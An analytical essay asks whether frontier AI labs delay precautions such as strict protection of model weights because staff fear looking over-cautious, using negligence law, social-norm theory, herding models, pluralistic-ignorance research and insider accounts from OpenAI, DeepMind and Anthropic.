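# Why AI labs delay adopting safety precautions their peers consider excessive

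## The question and the argument to be tested

Suppose an engineer at a company that trains advanced AI models thinks the files that make up its best model should be kept on machines with no internet connection, and that nobody should be able to open them without a second person present. She has never proposed this, because she believes her colleagues would call it paranoid and she would rather use her influence with them on something else. She doesn't know what they actually think, and half of them might agree with her.

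Her rule is a precaution, meaning a measure that lowers the chance or harm of an accident, theft or misuse but requires money or time, or reduces openness. AI companies choose most of their precautions for themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review written with guidance from over 100 experts, describes AI risk management as still largely voluntary, with a few jurisdictions starting to turn some practices into law. What a company adopts, and when, therefore depends a good deal on what its staff will propose and what its leaders are willing to be seen doing. The engineer's silence suggests that adoption can be slow partly because people expect colleagues and rivals to think a measure excessive. Precautions are also expensive, a rival that skips them may get ahead, and many well-informed people sincerely think the dangers are too small to justify them.

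### Labs, weights and precautions

A frontier lab is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, uses "frontier" for models that match or exceed the most advanced ones at the time of their development.

Training a model means adjusting a very large collection of numbers, called weights, until the model does its tasks well. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how openly developers should release their models, describes weights as the parameters that define a model's behaviour. Because weights are data, anyone who copies them has the model.

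The engineer's rule guards the weights against theft. RAND grades such protection in five levels, according to the attacker it would stop. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, lists amateurs at level 1, cybercrime syndicates and disloyal insiders at level 3, and states that have made the lab a priority target at level 5. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended the scale from weights to the know-how behind them. They judged that levels 1 and 2 were close to ordinary good practice and would burden daily work little. Levels 4 and 5 would change how an organisation runs, requiring isolated and shielded rooms, vetting to government standards, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Know-how is harder to protect than weights, which a lab can keep on a few secured servers, but strict rules about weights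 also affect researchers' daily work. *Implications of the AI security gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists some of the drawbacks. Researchers might be unable to take much data out of an experiment, and they would have fewer colleagues to discuss ideas with and see fewer results from other teams.

A lab can also withhold a model, wholly or in part. It may keep the weights and let the public use the model through its own servers. In a restricted release, it gives the model to selected users first, or only to them, because of what others might do with it. Publishing the weights is the only step a lab cannot reverse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that nobody can recall weights after release, and that outsiders can then remove the safeguards more easily and run the model unmonitored.

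Finally, a safety framework is a lab's published policy saying which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards each would require. METR, a research organisation, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies as of December 2025. One threshold in Anthropic's framework at that time was whether a model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All twelve frameworks covered safeguards on the use of a model, eleven covered the security of model weights, and eight set conditions under which the company would stop developing a model. A framework is therefore partly a set of promises about the other precautions, and publishing it gives outsiders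 something to hold the company to. A California law, Senate Bill 53, requires large developers to write, follow and publish one.

### Being excessive and looking excessive

Whether a precaution is excessive depends on the burden it imposes and the harm it prevents, but whether it looks excessive also depends on the observer. In *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*, Joe Wilkins relayed a newspaper report about new physical security at the company, which had said that Chinese rivals had targeted it. If OpenAI was right about the rivals, the fingerprint scanners may have been a modest response, so the word "paranoid" in the headline doesn't show that the precautions were excessive.

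For the question of cost and benefit there is a well-known formula from American law. In January 1944 a barge called the Anna C broke loose from a Manhattan pier, struck a tanker whose propeller holed her, and sank with a cargo of flour. Tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept her afloat. But her attendant had gone ashore the evening before, and nobody aboard could notice the leak. Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on the barge. He named three quantities: the probability of the accident (P), the loss if it happens (L) and the burden of the precaution (B). An owner who omits the precaution is at fault if

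B < P × L.

Turned round, a precaution is excessive when B is greater than P × L. (If it only reduces the risk, P should be the amount by which it lowers the probability.)

Suppose the engineer's rule would cost the lab $20 million a year in slower work and would prevent any theft of the weights, and that a theft would do $10 billion of harm. The rule is then worth its cost if the chance of theft without it is above 0.2% a year. A colleague who puts the chance at 1% should support the rule, since it would save $100 million a year in expected harm. One who puts it at 0.05% should oppose the rule, since it would save only $5 million a year, a quarter of its cost. They disagree about a small probability that neither has a good way to measure, and in practice they would also disagree about the $10 billion.

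A clean record does little to settle whether the engineer is right. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended a rule of thumb to surgeons who had never seen a particular complication: after n operations without one, the true risk per operation may still be as high as 3/n. If the risk is p each time, the chance of n clean operations in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the largest p that still gives a clean run a 5% chance is about 3/n (the approximation is good for n above 30). If ten labs had each gone five years without a theft, that would make 50 clean lab-years, and the yearly risk per lab could still be as high as 6%, thirty times the engineer's break-even point. Lowering that limit to one in 500 would take 1,500 clean lab-years. Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that labs notice every theft and that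 the weights are no more tempting now than they were five years ago. But the true risk could also be far below one in 500, so none of this shows that she is right.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Labs deciding whether to adopt a precaution face much the same dilemma. Even afterwards, it is not always clear whether a precaution was needed, because if it worked, the harm did not happen. *The Prophet’s Paradox* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, gives the example of a critic who cited the 1980s warnings about ozone depletion and skin cancer as predictions of a disaster that never came. It never came partly because governments heeded the warnings and agreed to cut the chemicals responsible.

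When people cannot work out whether a precaution is worth taking, they tend to look at what everyone else does. Hand addressed this habit in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), fifteen years before the Anna C case. Two tugs had lost coal barges in a gale off New Jersey in March 1928. With working radio receivers, they would have heard the forecast and could have taken shelter. Only one line of tugs on that coast supplied its crews with receivers, so the owner could say that it had followed the general practice of the trade. Hand still held the tugs liable. He wrote that common practice is usually reasonable but never sets the standard, since "a whole calling may have unduly lagged". However, Hand was writing after the gale, while a lab has to choose its precautions before it knows whether they will be needed.

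### Norms

In that case, another tug master had put into harbour while the weather still looked fair, because of an earlier forecast and a slightly falling barometer. Hand allowed that this master was perhaps over-cautious. Three other tows followed him in. Their masters had the same forecast or its equivalent and were undecided, and seeing him go in helped them decide.

Those masters were responding to what others were doing. *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) calls this a descriptive norm and distinguishes it from an injunctive norm, which concerns what most people approve or disapprove of. People follow a descriptive norm because they assume that what everyone does is probably sensible, and an injunctive norm because they expect praise or blame. The two norms can conflict. In one experiment, the researchers put handbills on car windscreens in a hospital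 car park and watched what 139 returning visitors did with them. On a clean floor 11% dropped the handbill, compared with 41% on a floor the researchers had littered, although general disapproval of littering was presumably the same in both cases. The gap was widest, 6% against 54%, when a stranger had just drawn the visitors' attention to the floor by dropping a handbill in front of them.

Inside a lab, it is easy to confuse what people do with what they approve of. An engineer can see that her lab has no two-person rule, but she has to guess whether her colleagues would approve of one, and the lab's practice is the most readily available clue. Inferring approval from practice is natural because people mostly approve of what they usually do, but the inference fails when many people dislike a practice and none of them has said so.

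The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues in *The Grammar of Society* that a social norm exists only if enough people believe it exists and expect enough others to follow it. People follow a norm partly because they believe both that others follow it and that others expect them to. Those who break it face informal penalties, from gossip to ostracism. On this account, private conviction does not sustain a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) distinguishes what a person thinks people ought to do from what that person thinks others believe people ought to do. Often only the latter, a second-order belief, affects behaviour, so a norm can last even though it is inefficient and widely unpopular.

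The norm at a lab would be a prohibition, something like "don't be alarmist", and prohibitions are hard to study. Bicchieri observes that when a norm forbids something, an outsider mostly sees nothing happen. To tell whether the norm prevented it or nobody wanted to do it anyway, the outsider has to find out what people believe and expect. Engineers would stay silent about the two-person rule if they were all intimidated, but also if they all thought the rule was a waste of time.

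### The argument in five premises

According to the explanation from embarrassment, the first of these is at least sometimes true. The full argument has five premises.

1. Some people at frontier labs privately favour a precaution that their lab has not adopted.
2. Being first to urge or adopt such a precaution costs reputation: standing, trust or influence lost by seeming over-cautious.
3. The people who favour it overestimate how many of their peers would disapprove.
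4. The expected disapproval accounts for a real part of the delay, beyond what competition, expense and sincere disagreement explain.
5. Once enough people or labs have visibly adopted the precaution, the rest follow quickly.

Each premise can be about people inside one lab or about labs among their rivals, and it may hold in one case but not the other. For example, engineers could speak freely at a company whose executives fear looking timid to the rest of the industry.

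Private support is easy to overstate because people often favor a precaution in general but stop supporting it when they learn its drawbacks. Premise 1 would be weaker if most staff, asked anonymously about a specific measure and its drawbacks, thought their lab's current approach was about right. It would also be weaker if supporters wanted the measure only on condition that every rival adopted it, because their concern would then be competition rather than embarrassment.

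Premise 2 fails if people who urge caution early keep or gain influence. A lab might even win customers by looking careful. The premise could also be wrong about why people lose influence, since groups are often cool towards anyone who asks them to change what they are doing. If someone who proposes loosening security loses as much standing as someone who proposes tightening it, the penalty is for proposing a change and has little to do with caution.

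Testing premise 3 requires measuring both what the members of a group privately think and what they guess the others in that group think. The premise is false if their guesses are accurate or overestimate the others' support. The choice of group matters because an engineer could misjudge her fellow engineers and still be right about the managers who decide. Without the premise, a weaker form of the argument could survive, since disapproval that people estimate correctly can also keep them quiet. But publishing the true numbers would not then lead anyone to speak up, because nobody would be mistaken about what the others think. If the premise is true, the group is in what social scientists call pluralistic ignorance, and information alone might help.

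The argument depends mostly on premise 4, which is also the hardest to test, because the other reasons for delay are nearly always present as well and a lab that held back out of embarrassment would probably cite expense. One test is to compare precautions that cost about the same but look different to peers, and another is to compare measures that outsiders can see with measures they can't. The premise is false if labs adopt the embarrassing precautions as fast as the respectable ones, or if price and competitive pressure predict adoption dates so well that they leave nothing for reputation to explain. At level 5 of the security levels described by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, expense could explain a long delay by itself, so a delay there is very little evidence about reputation. Delays at levels 1 and 2 are a better test because expense is a much weaker excuse there.

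If premise 5 is true, adoption should start slowly and then speed up sharply, a pattern called tipping. It would count against the premise if adoption rose slowly and steadily, stalled after two or three labs, or moved only when a law required it, or if labs copied a precaution in name and then quietly weakened it. A sudden rush of adoption is not quite enough to confirm the premise, because several labs might tighten security in the same month after reading about the same theft, without any of them caring what the others did.

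## What it costs a researcher or a lab to look over-cautious

According to premise 2, the first researcher or lab to urge or adopt a precaution loses standing for it. One reason to expect this is that colleagues can see a precaution's drawbacks but usually not what it prevents.

Suppose the engineer's lab adopts her two-person rule, and the colleague who put the chance of theft at 1% a year was right. The rule is then worth five times its cost, but there is a 95% chance that nobody would have taken the weights over five years even without it. If twenty such labs adopted the rule, staff at about nineteen of them would put up with it for five years and gain nothing. At the twentieth, it would stop a thief, quite possibly without anyone noticing. Staff at all twenty would remember the inconvenience, and their labs' records would look much the same, showing slower work and no theft.

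Some professions, such as drug regulation, have the opposite bias, toward too much caution. Reporters can find the victims of a harmful medicine that a regulator approved, but patients who die waiting for a good one may never have heard of it. The direction of the bias depends on which mistakes people can trace to whoever made them. At a lab, everyone knows who asked for the rule that slows them down. If there is no rule and somebody steals the model's weights, the blame is shared by everyone who did without one, including any other labs that worked the same way.

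### Herding and conformity

John Maynard Keynes wrote in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936) that, for professional investors, "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), by the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein, models how this could be true.

In their model, managers decide one after another whether to make an investment. Each manager is either skilled or unskilled, and nobody knows which, including the managers themselves. A skilled manager gets a hint about whether the investment is good, while an unskilled one gets noise that feels like a hint. Skilled managers tend to get the same hint because they are looking at the same reality, but the noise differs from one unskilled manager to the next. Employers later judge the managers' skill from what each one decided and how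 things turned out.

Suppose half of all managers are able, that the hint they share is right 70% of the time, and that a poor manager's noise is right half the time. Ann decides, and then Ben does. If employers assume that both followed their own hints, Bayes' rule gives the chance they should assign to Ben's being able:

| Outcome | Chance that Ben is able |
|---|---|
| Ben and Ann both right | 64% |
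| Ben and Ann both wrong | 53% |
| Ben right, Ann wrong | 47% |
| Ben wrong, Ann right | 20% |

Two able managers would have agreed, so Ben's reputation rises above its initial 50% if he is wrong along with Ann and falls below it if he is right on his own.

If Ben's hint contradicts Ann's decision, the two hints cancel out, so for all he knows the investment is as likely to be good as bad, and going his own way would leave him with a reputation of 33% on average. If he copies Ann, employers who know that managers copy will learn nothing about him, and his reputation stays at 50%, so he copies her. Nobody finds out what his own hint was, and the next manager is in the same position.

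Ann and Ben could be the heads of security at two labs. If both let any researcher open the weights and both have them stolen, people will tend to conclude that the attackers were very good. If only one of them locks the weights away, at great expense, and nothing happens to either lab, that person looks like a poor judge of risk. Scharfstein and Stein's result depends on able people having similar information, since otherwise disagreeing with a colleague would be no sign of poor judgement. This condition probably holds fairly well for AI researchers, who read the same papers and move between the same few companies. But the model doesn't favour carelessness, since Ben would also have locked up his weights if Ann had locked up hers.

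B. Douglas Bernheim's *A Theory of Conformity* (1994) models a different kind of reputation, in which people are esteemed for their preferences rather than their judgment. They care both about doing what they prefer and about esteem, which is highest for those thought to have preferences in the middle of the range. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so everyone infers them from behaviour. If people care only a little about esteem, each shifts their behaviour somewhat towards the middle, and an observer can still work out who wants what. If they care about it enough, a large group in the middle all behave identically although they want different things, and only people with extreme preferences behave differently.

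Suppose a lab's staff differ in how strict they want security to be, on a scale from 0 to 10, and they most esteem people who seem to want 5. Everyone who wants between 3 and 7 might then say 5. An engineer who wants 6 can't safely say so, because the only people who ever ask for more than 5 are those who want more than 7, and her colleagues would assume she was one of them. People can therefore lose a lot of esteem by departing slightly from the norm.

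Calling an engineer "paranoid" damages her reputation by implying both that she misjudges risks and that she is a suspicious or anxious person.

### When it is worth speaking up

A simple rule puts these costs next to the ordinary ones. A person speaks up, or a lab adopts a measure, if

b > k + r·q.

Here b is the benefit of the precaution, k is the money, time and effort it takes, r is the loss of reputation if every peer disapproved, and q is the share of peers the person or lab expects to disapprove. b, k and r are in the same units. If r is zero, the formula reduces to Hand's comparison of the burden of a precaution with the harm it prevents.

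Let b = 10, k = 4 and r = 12. If the engineer believes that 70% of her peers would disapprove, the total cost is 4 + 12 × 0.7 = 12.4, which is more than b, so she says nothing. If she believes that 30% would, the total cost is 7.6 and she goes ahead, although the measure would do the same good in both cases. The break-even value of q is (b − k)/r, which is 0.5 here.

Reputation doesn't always decide the matter. If r were below 6, the measure would go ahead even if she expected all her peers to disapprove, and if k were above 10, it would fail even if she expected them all to approve. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on protecting the models that labs use internally, warns that proposals which ignore the cost of implementation will lead to further inertia, and asks their designers to consider the people who would have to live with them. A version of the two-person rule that took ten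 seconds to follow would have a lower k, and might succeed even if nobody's opinion of caution changed.

The engineer also has to consider the chance that her proposal fails, since it then does no good. Suppose adoption would be worth 10 to her, and she expects 70% of her peers to object and so gives the proposal a 30% chance. Then b is 3, which is less than k, so she would stay silent even if losing the argument did not harm her reputation. The peers who might think less of her often also decide whether to adopt the proposal, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether she fears embarrassment or just expects to lose.

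### The security memo at OpenAI

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on an OpenAI team looking for ways to control AI systems more capable than people. In 2023 he wrote an internal memo arguing that the company's security was far too weak to stop foreign states from stealing its model weights or most important research secrets. He described what followed in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He showed the memo to a few colleagues and a couple of the company's leaders, and most of them called it helpful. A few weeks later, after a major security incident, he sent it to a couple of board members. Within days he learned that the leadership was very unhappy with him, apparently because the board had pressed them about security. The human resources department gave him an official warning, and its representative told him that worrying about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party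 was racist and unconstructive.

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in the spring of 2024 and told employees that he had leaked information. He said the alleged leak was a document about future safety and security measures, which he had shared with three outside researchers after removing a sensitive detail, and that such sharing was normal practice at OpenAI. He also said the company told him it was firing him rather than just warning him because he had already received a warning over an earlier memo.

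*A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times story reprinted in The Star, includes OpenAI's reply. Liz Bourgeois, a spokesperson, said that the company appreciated Aschenbrenner's concerns, that they "did not lead to his separation", and that it disagreed with many of his later claims. CryptoSlate quotes more of her statement, including that OpenAI had dealt with the incident and told its board about it before he joined. The incident in the newspaper story was a break-in to the company's internal messaging system in early 2023. The one Aschenbrenner described happened while he was working there, a few weeks after he wrote the memo, so either there were two incidents or one of the accounts has the order wrong.

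Even if Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, the memo did him little harm while only colleagues and managers had seen it. The trouble started when he went over the managers' heads, which Patel pointed out a defender of the company might object to. Aschenbrenner conceded that he had not been at his most diplomatic. He had also declined to sign the letter that most employees signed during the dispute between the board and the chief executive, Sam Altman, and had challenged the leadership about its public commitments. Any of these could have damaged his standing even if no one thought him over-cautious.

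The remark about racism is better evidence for premise 2, because it is an objection to the worry itself. But it is a charge of prejudice, and someone might dread sounding prejudiced about China without minding sounding timid. A request for better security that didn't mention China might have met less resistance. Aschenbrenner also complained that managers called security their number one priority but put other things first when basic measures required serious money or a sacrifice elsewhere. That sounds more like concern about expense or competition than fear of embarrassment.

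### What other insiders have said

*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), a study of AI risks that the firm Gladstone AI finished for the US State Department in February 2024, drew on thirteen months of work and more than 200 conversations with officials, cloud providers, outside experts and contacts at frontier labs. *On the Gladstone Report* (Zvi, 2024), a blogger's review, quotes Edouard Harris as saying that many technical researchers were far more concerned than their labs admitted in public, and that many would speak only anonymously. A running joke at one lab was reportedly that its poor security did more to advance the AI of America's adversaries than the adversaries did themselves.

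These interviews support premise 1 better than premise 2. People who joke openly about bad security are not very afraid of seeming to care about it. The anonymity does suggest fear, but an employee who talks to a government contractor about her lab's weaknesses has reason to fear her employer whatever her peers think of caution. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* describes a statement from the same week, in which current and former OpenAI employees asked for stronger whistleblower protection because many of them feared retaliation. Retaliation differs from ridicule, and a lab could stop retaliating without changing anyone's opinion of the precaution.

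According to Gladstone's own summary, executives and staff had publicly acknowledged the dangers, but competition still pushed the labs to invest in capabilities at the expense of safety and security. Gladstone also told The Washington Times (2024) about researchers who took their laptops to a nearby Starbucks to work, and about a security official who was not worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled his lab's. He had overlooked that a thief might keep the theft secret. He seems to have been sincerely mistaken, and if so he would have opposed stricter rules however popular they were. Zvi mostly agreed with the study's conclusions but thought its presentation should not convince an informed sceptic. That seems right, since the stories are anonymous and second-hand.

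In September 2025, an online post urged safety researchers at AI labs to say publicly that the race to build superintelligence should stop. In the discussion under the post, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind declined, expecting that a statement would either go unnoticed or annoy people inside the lab. The researcher worried less about dismissal than about senior figures coming to see safety researchers in general as radical troublemakers, and thought this had probably already happened to some extent after several waves of departures from OpenAI. Even a researcher with no fear for her own career might therefore hold back, because speaking out could reduce her colleagues' influence as well as her own.

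The same researcher doubted that even 50 of the labs' thousands of employees would publicly call for a stop, but thought internal memos and frank comments in company-wide channels would carry less risk and might achieve more. If so, r is much smaller for the engineer than for somebody who tells a podcast audience that the whole industry should shut down, because her proposal concerns one rule at one company and can stay internal.

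Another participant, who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, described "PR risks" as a kind of herd mentality. This researcher argued that very few people act on their own view, and almost everyone tracks what everyone else is tracking. While at OpenAI, the researcher had felt a vague fear of talking publicly, but in hindsight often couldn't identify anything concrete worth fearing. At one point the researcher was roughly indifferent about leaving the company, yet was still scared of making people angry enough to get fired. Of all the testimony, this comes closest to the explanation from embarrassment. It also suggests that people can overestimate r, the size of the penalty, as well as q.

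By contrast, someone in the discussion who worked on capabilities at Anthropic regularly told colleagues that a global moratorium would be better than the present course, and had not suffered much for it, but expected other labs to be less tolerant. A participant who opposed a pause still wanted OpenAI's employees to feel free to argue for one. The DeepMind researcher pointed out that people who don't make such statements may simply disagree with them. In a separate exchange, a former OpenAI researcher named better security as the clearest example of a measure the company ought to take, but said it had played no significant part in the decision to leave. If it had, the researcher would have first looked harder at the existing security and raised specific objections. The researcher thus favoured a precaution without pressing very hard for it, and did not mention embarrassment.

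It is difficult to estimate from these stories how often people lose standing for being cautious. People who ask for tighter security and get a polite hearing have no story to tell a reporter, and people who keep quiet out of fear usually keep quiet about the fear too, so the stories could make the penalty look either more or less common than it is. They also include nobody who proposed loosening security, for comparison. A lab could make that comparison fairly easily by having its managers rate two versions of a memo that differ only in whether the writer wants to add a control or remove one.

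### Who is watching

One objection to premise 2 is that labs seem to want to appear careful. When the New York Times asked OpenAI about the 2023 break-in, its head of security, Matt Knight, replied that the company had begun investing in security years before ChatGPT. Google DeepMind told members of Congress in 2023 that it was rethinking how it published research because of what China might do with it, according to The Washington Times. Neither company would have advertised its caution to reporters and legislators if it had expected to be harmed by doing so.

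Caution can also attract recruits. OpenAI publicly promised a fifth of its computing power to Aschenbrenner's team for long-term safety research, and he told Patel that many people had joined because of the promise. He also said the company did not keep it, because something else was always more urgent. If he is right, OpenAI gained recruits by announcing the precaution but would have had to give up computing power to carry it out.

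This kind of goodwill counts toward b in the rule. Suppose a reputation for care among customers and recruits is worth 3 to the lab, so b rises from 10 to 13. The break-even value of q rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the lab adopts the measure even if it expects 70% of its peers to disapprove, since 13 is more than 12.4. But customers don't know who proposed the measure, so the lab gets the extra 3 while the engineer still faces the same colleagues with b at 10. A company can therefore benefit from looking careful while the employees who ask for care end up worse off, unless its managers deliberately reward them.

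Aschenbrenner's views, which by his account had irritated his managers at OpenAI, later proved valuable to investors and profitable for him. Two months after his dismissal, he published a long essay about AI that went viral, and Fortune (2025) reported that he turned it into the investment thesis of a hedge fund.

The general public is harder to please. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, said publicly that he put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, and that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many people saw this as either a disastrous communications mistake or a deliberate attempt to market the company through fear. Warning people about one's own product is an unusual kind of caution, though, and a lab can quietly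 improve the security of its model weights without frightening anyone.

None of the insiders describes a lab whose rivals thought less of it for tightening security. Their testimony supports premise 2 better for individuals than for labs, and the harm to individuals seems to come mostly from managers, when a demand embarrasses those managers in front of a board or the public. A lab that tightens security probably has most to fear from its own researchers, who lose time and freedom and can find work elsewhere.

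On this view, labs have very little reputational incentive to adopt the two-person rule, because researchers run into it every time they want to open the weights and customers never see it. Anyone outside a lab can read its published safety framework, while most of the staff could go for months without noticing it. If reputation matters as much as premise 2 implies, we would expect labs to have been quicker to publish frameworks than to restrict who can open the weights.

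## Pluralistic ignorance: how a group misjudges its own opinion

The engineer uses q, her estimate of how many peers would disapprove, to decide whether to speak up. According to premise 3, most people who favour a precaution misjudge this number in the same direction.

The psychologist Floyd Allport described this kind of collective mistake in 1924, and in 1931 he and his student Daniel Katz named it pluralistic ignorance. Katz had surveyed college students and found that most white fraternity members had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities. They kept voting to exclude minorities because they believed most other members objected. Miller (2023), in *A century of pluralistic ignorance*, points out that these votes are puzzling because the tolerant members were the majority. If they had been a minority, they would have had good reason to expect disapproval.

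### The gap between two averages

Miller defines pluralistic ignorance as a difference between what the members of a group are like, on average, and what they think the group is like. To measure it, a researcher can ask everyone how strongly they favour the two-person rule, from 0 to 10, and how strongly they think the group favours it on average. Then

gap = average estimate − average private attitude.

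Suppose a team of five engineers gives these answers:

| Engineer | Own support | Estimate of the team's average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 3 |
| C | 7 | 4 |
| D | 8 | 5 |
| E | 10 | 6 |
| Average | 7 | 4 |

The gap is 4 − 7 = −3. Four of the five lean towards the rule (anything above 5), but only E thinks the team does. If each speaks only when the team seems to be in favour, only E will say anything.

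Some writers use the term more loosely. *Pluralistic ignorance*, a history of the idea in management research, applies it to an individual who mistakenly believes that others hold the opposite opinion. By that definition, the engineer could be in pluralistic ignorance even if nobody else were mistaken. Premise 3 depends on Miller's definition, because if just one person is mistaken, the proposal is delayed only until someone else makes it.

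The gap between actual and perceived disapproval can also be too small to affect whether people speak up. With the figures used earlier for the benefit, effort and reputational penalty (b = 10, k = 4 and r = 12), speaking up was worthwhile if q was below 0.5. Suppose that 30% of peers would really disapprove. If everyone believes the share is 45%, the effort and expected penalty add up to 4 + 12 × 0.45 = 9.4, which is less than the benefit, so supporters still speak up. If everyone believes it is 55%, the total is 10.6 and supporters stay silent.

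### Neighbouring ideas

False consensus is people's tendency to assume that others are more like themselves than they really are. The five engineers show some sign of this too, since those who like the rule more also guess that the team likes it more. But suppose they had guessed 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The average guess would then be 7, which is correct, because the low and high guesses cancel out. So if supporters of a precaution expect more support for it than opponents do, that is not evidence for or against premise 3.

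Preference falsification is the economist Timur Kuran's term for publicly misrepresenting what one wants because of how others would react. It often causes pluralistic ignorance, but either can occur without the other. The employees of a tyrannical boss may all praise his plan while knowing that everyone hates it. In another company, nobody may be lying, but people may still misjudge the general opinion because they hear only from the most talkative. Only the second company's employees would learn something new about their colleagues' opinions from an anonymous poll.

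The political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann described what she called the spiral of silence. A vocal minority seems to be the majority, so members of the real majority go quiet or play along, which strengthens the impression. Pluralistic ignorance is the mistaken belief about the group's opinion that such a spiral produces.

With diffusion of responsibility, people notice a problem and leave it to someone else. An engineer who assumes the security team has already asked for a two-person rule may be right about everyone's opinion. Telling her that most colleagues agree with her might even make her less likely to act, because so many others could act instead.

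### How hidden doubt stays hidden

The five engineers may not discover their mistake even though they work together and can talk. In large groups, one obstacle is that the people who talk most may be untypical. Studies of prisons found that guards and inmates each thought their own side was more hostile to the other than it was, partly because hardliners made themselves the spokesmen. *The Effects of the Outdoor Action Frosh Trip on Freshmen's Adaptation* (Wardwell, 1999) retells a 1932 study of a small town where a church leader, "Mrs. Salt", loudly defended strict views. People rarely contradicted her in public, and church members believed that the others privately agreed with her much more than they did themselves. At a lab, someone who constantly posts in the company-wide chat about delays could have the same effect.

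People in a small group can all see each other, but they may all be hiding what they think. The psychologists Dale Miller and Cathy McFarland gave people an almost incomprehensible paper to read and told them they could find the experimenter if they had really serious trouble with it. On average, participants predicted that 37% of the others would ask for help, but nobody did.

In a second experiment, people read the paper in groups of three to eight. The researchers told some groups that they could ask for help, and again nobody did. The other groups had no option to ask. Participants who could ask rated their own understanding lower, relative to the others', than participants who couldn't. Those who could ask apparently took the others' silence as a sign of understanding, although they knew their own silence wasn't one. The groups differed only in whether they could ask, so the result is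 good evidence for this explanation.

People make this mistake partly because they feel their own fear of embarrassment directly and can only guess at anyone else's. They also overestimate how much their feelings show. Someone who thinks she looks worried, and sees nobody else looking worried, will conclude that she is the only one. Miller adds that people who hint at an objection tend to think the hint was clearer than it was. At the lab where staff reportedly joked about poor security, each person who joked may have thought he had registered a protest, even though his colleagues didn't take it as one.

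Meeting more people does little to correct pluralistic ignorance if they are all pretending too, but it sometimes lessens over time. Miller cites Swiss research that found pluralistic ignorance about parenting by female couples, which was a new controversy at the time, but not about working mothers, which was an old one. If labs are similar, premise 3 is more plausible for precautions that staff have just started discussing than for ones they have argued about for years.

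### Drinking at Princeton

Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller published the best-known studies of pluralistic ignorance in 1993. At Princeton, much of students' social life took place in clubs that served free alcohol three nights a week. Prentice and Miller asked students there how comfortable they felt with the drinking habits on campus, and how comfortable they thought the average undergraduate felt. Students rated themselves as much less comfortable than they rated the average undergraduate. They also thought that students' opinions were more uniform than they were.

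This first study had two weaknesses. All the students rated themselves first, which might have affected their second answer, and "the average student" is an abstract person. In a second study, Prentice and Miller varied the order and asked about friends instead, and they still found the gap.

In the third study, second-year students answered questions in September and again in December. Over those months, the men's attitudes moved towards what they wrongly believed was the norm, while the women's did not. Mistaken beliefs about a group can therefore come true. Engineers who wanted a two-person rule, but wrongly supposed that their colleagues despised it, might come to despise it themselves. A survey at that point would find that they judged each other's opinions correctly, and premise 3 would look false even though an earlier misunderstanding had stopped the proposal.

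The fourth study is closest to the case of a precaution because it involved a new restriction. Princeton had just banned beer kegs, and students thought the average student disliked the ban more than they did. Students who thought their own view differed from the average student's were less willing to collect signatures or spend time on a protest. They also expected to attend fewer reunions and were less likely to say they would donate to the university later.

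A 1986 survey by Wesley Perkins and Alan Berkowitz had already found a similar pattern. *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (Schroeder and Prentice, 1998), which tests whether correcting the mistake changes behaviour, summarises the results. Almost two thirds of the students agreed with the moderate statement that getting drunk occasionally was fine if it did not interfere with grades or responsibilities. Fewer than 20% chose either of two more permissive statements for themselves, but over 60% chose one of them to describe the attitude on campus.

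All these figures depend on students answering honestly about themselves. The Society Pages, a sociology site, raised this problem about a survey in which students said they drank and used drugs less than others did. If they were under-reporting, their guesses about other people may have been closer to the truth than their answers about themselves. In a commentary in the journal *Addiction*, Kypri and MacLennan concluded that pluralistic ignorance among students is probably real, but that its link to how much they drink is still uncertain. At an AI lab, people would be tempted to overstate their support for precautions, because doing so sounds responsible.

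### The smoke-filled room

In 1968 Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in questionnaires in a room and then let smoke drift in through a vent. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. If people in groups of three had each been as likely to report it as they were alone, at least one person would have done so in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Somebody reported it in only three of the eight groups (38%), and only one of the 24 people did so within the first four minutes. When a student sat with two actors whom the researchers had told to stay calm, the student reported the smoke 10% of the time.

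The experiment leaves little doubt that being with others made people slower to report the smoke, but eight groups are too few to show by how much. Three out of eight is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 76%. Dominic Abrams, a psychologist who later repeated the experiment for a film, recalled that people were always slower when they were not alone, but he never wrote up the results.

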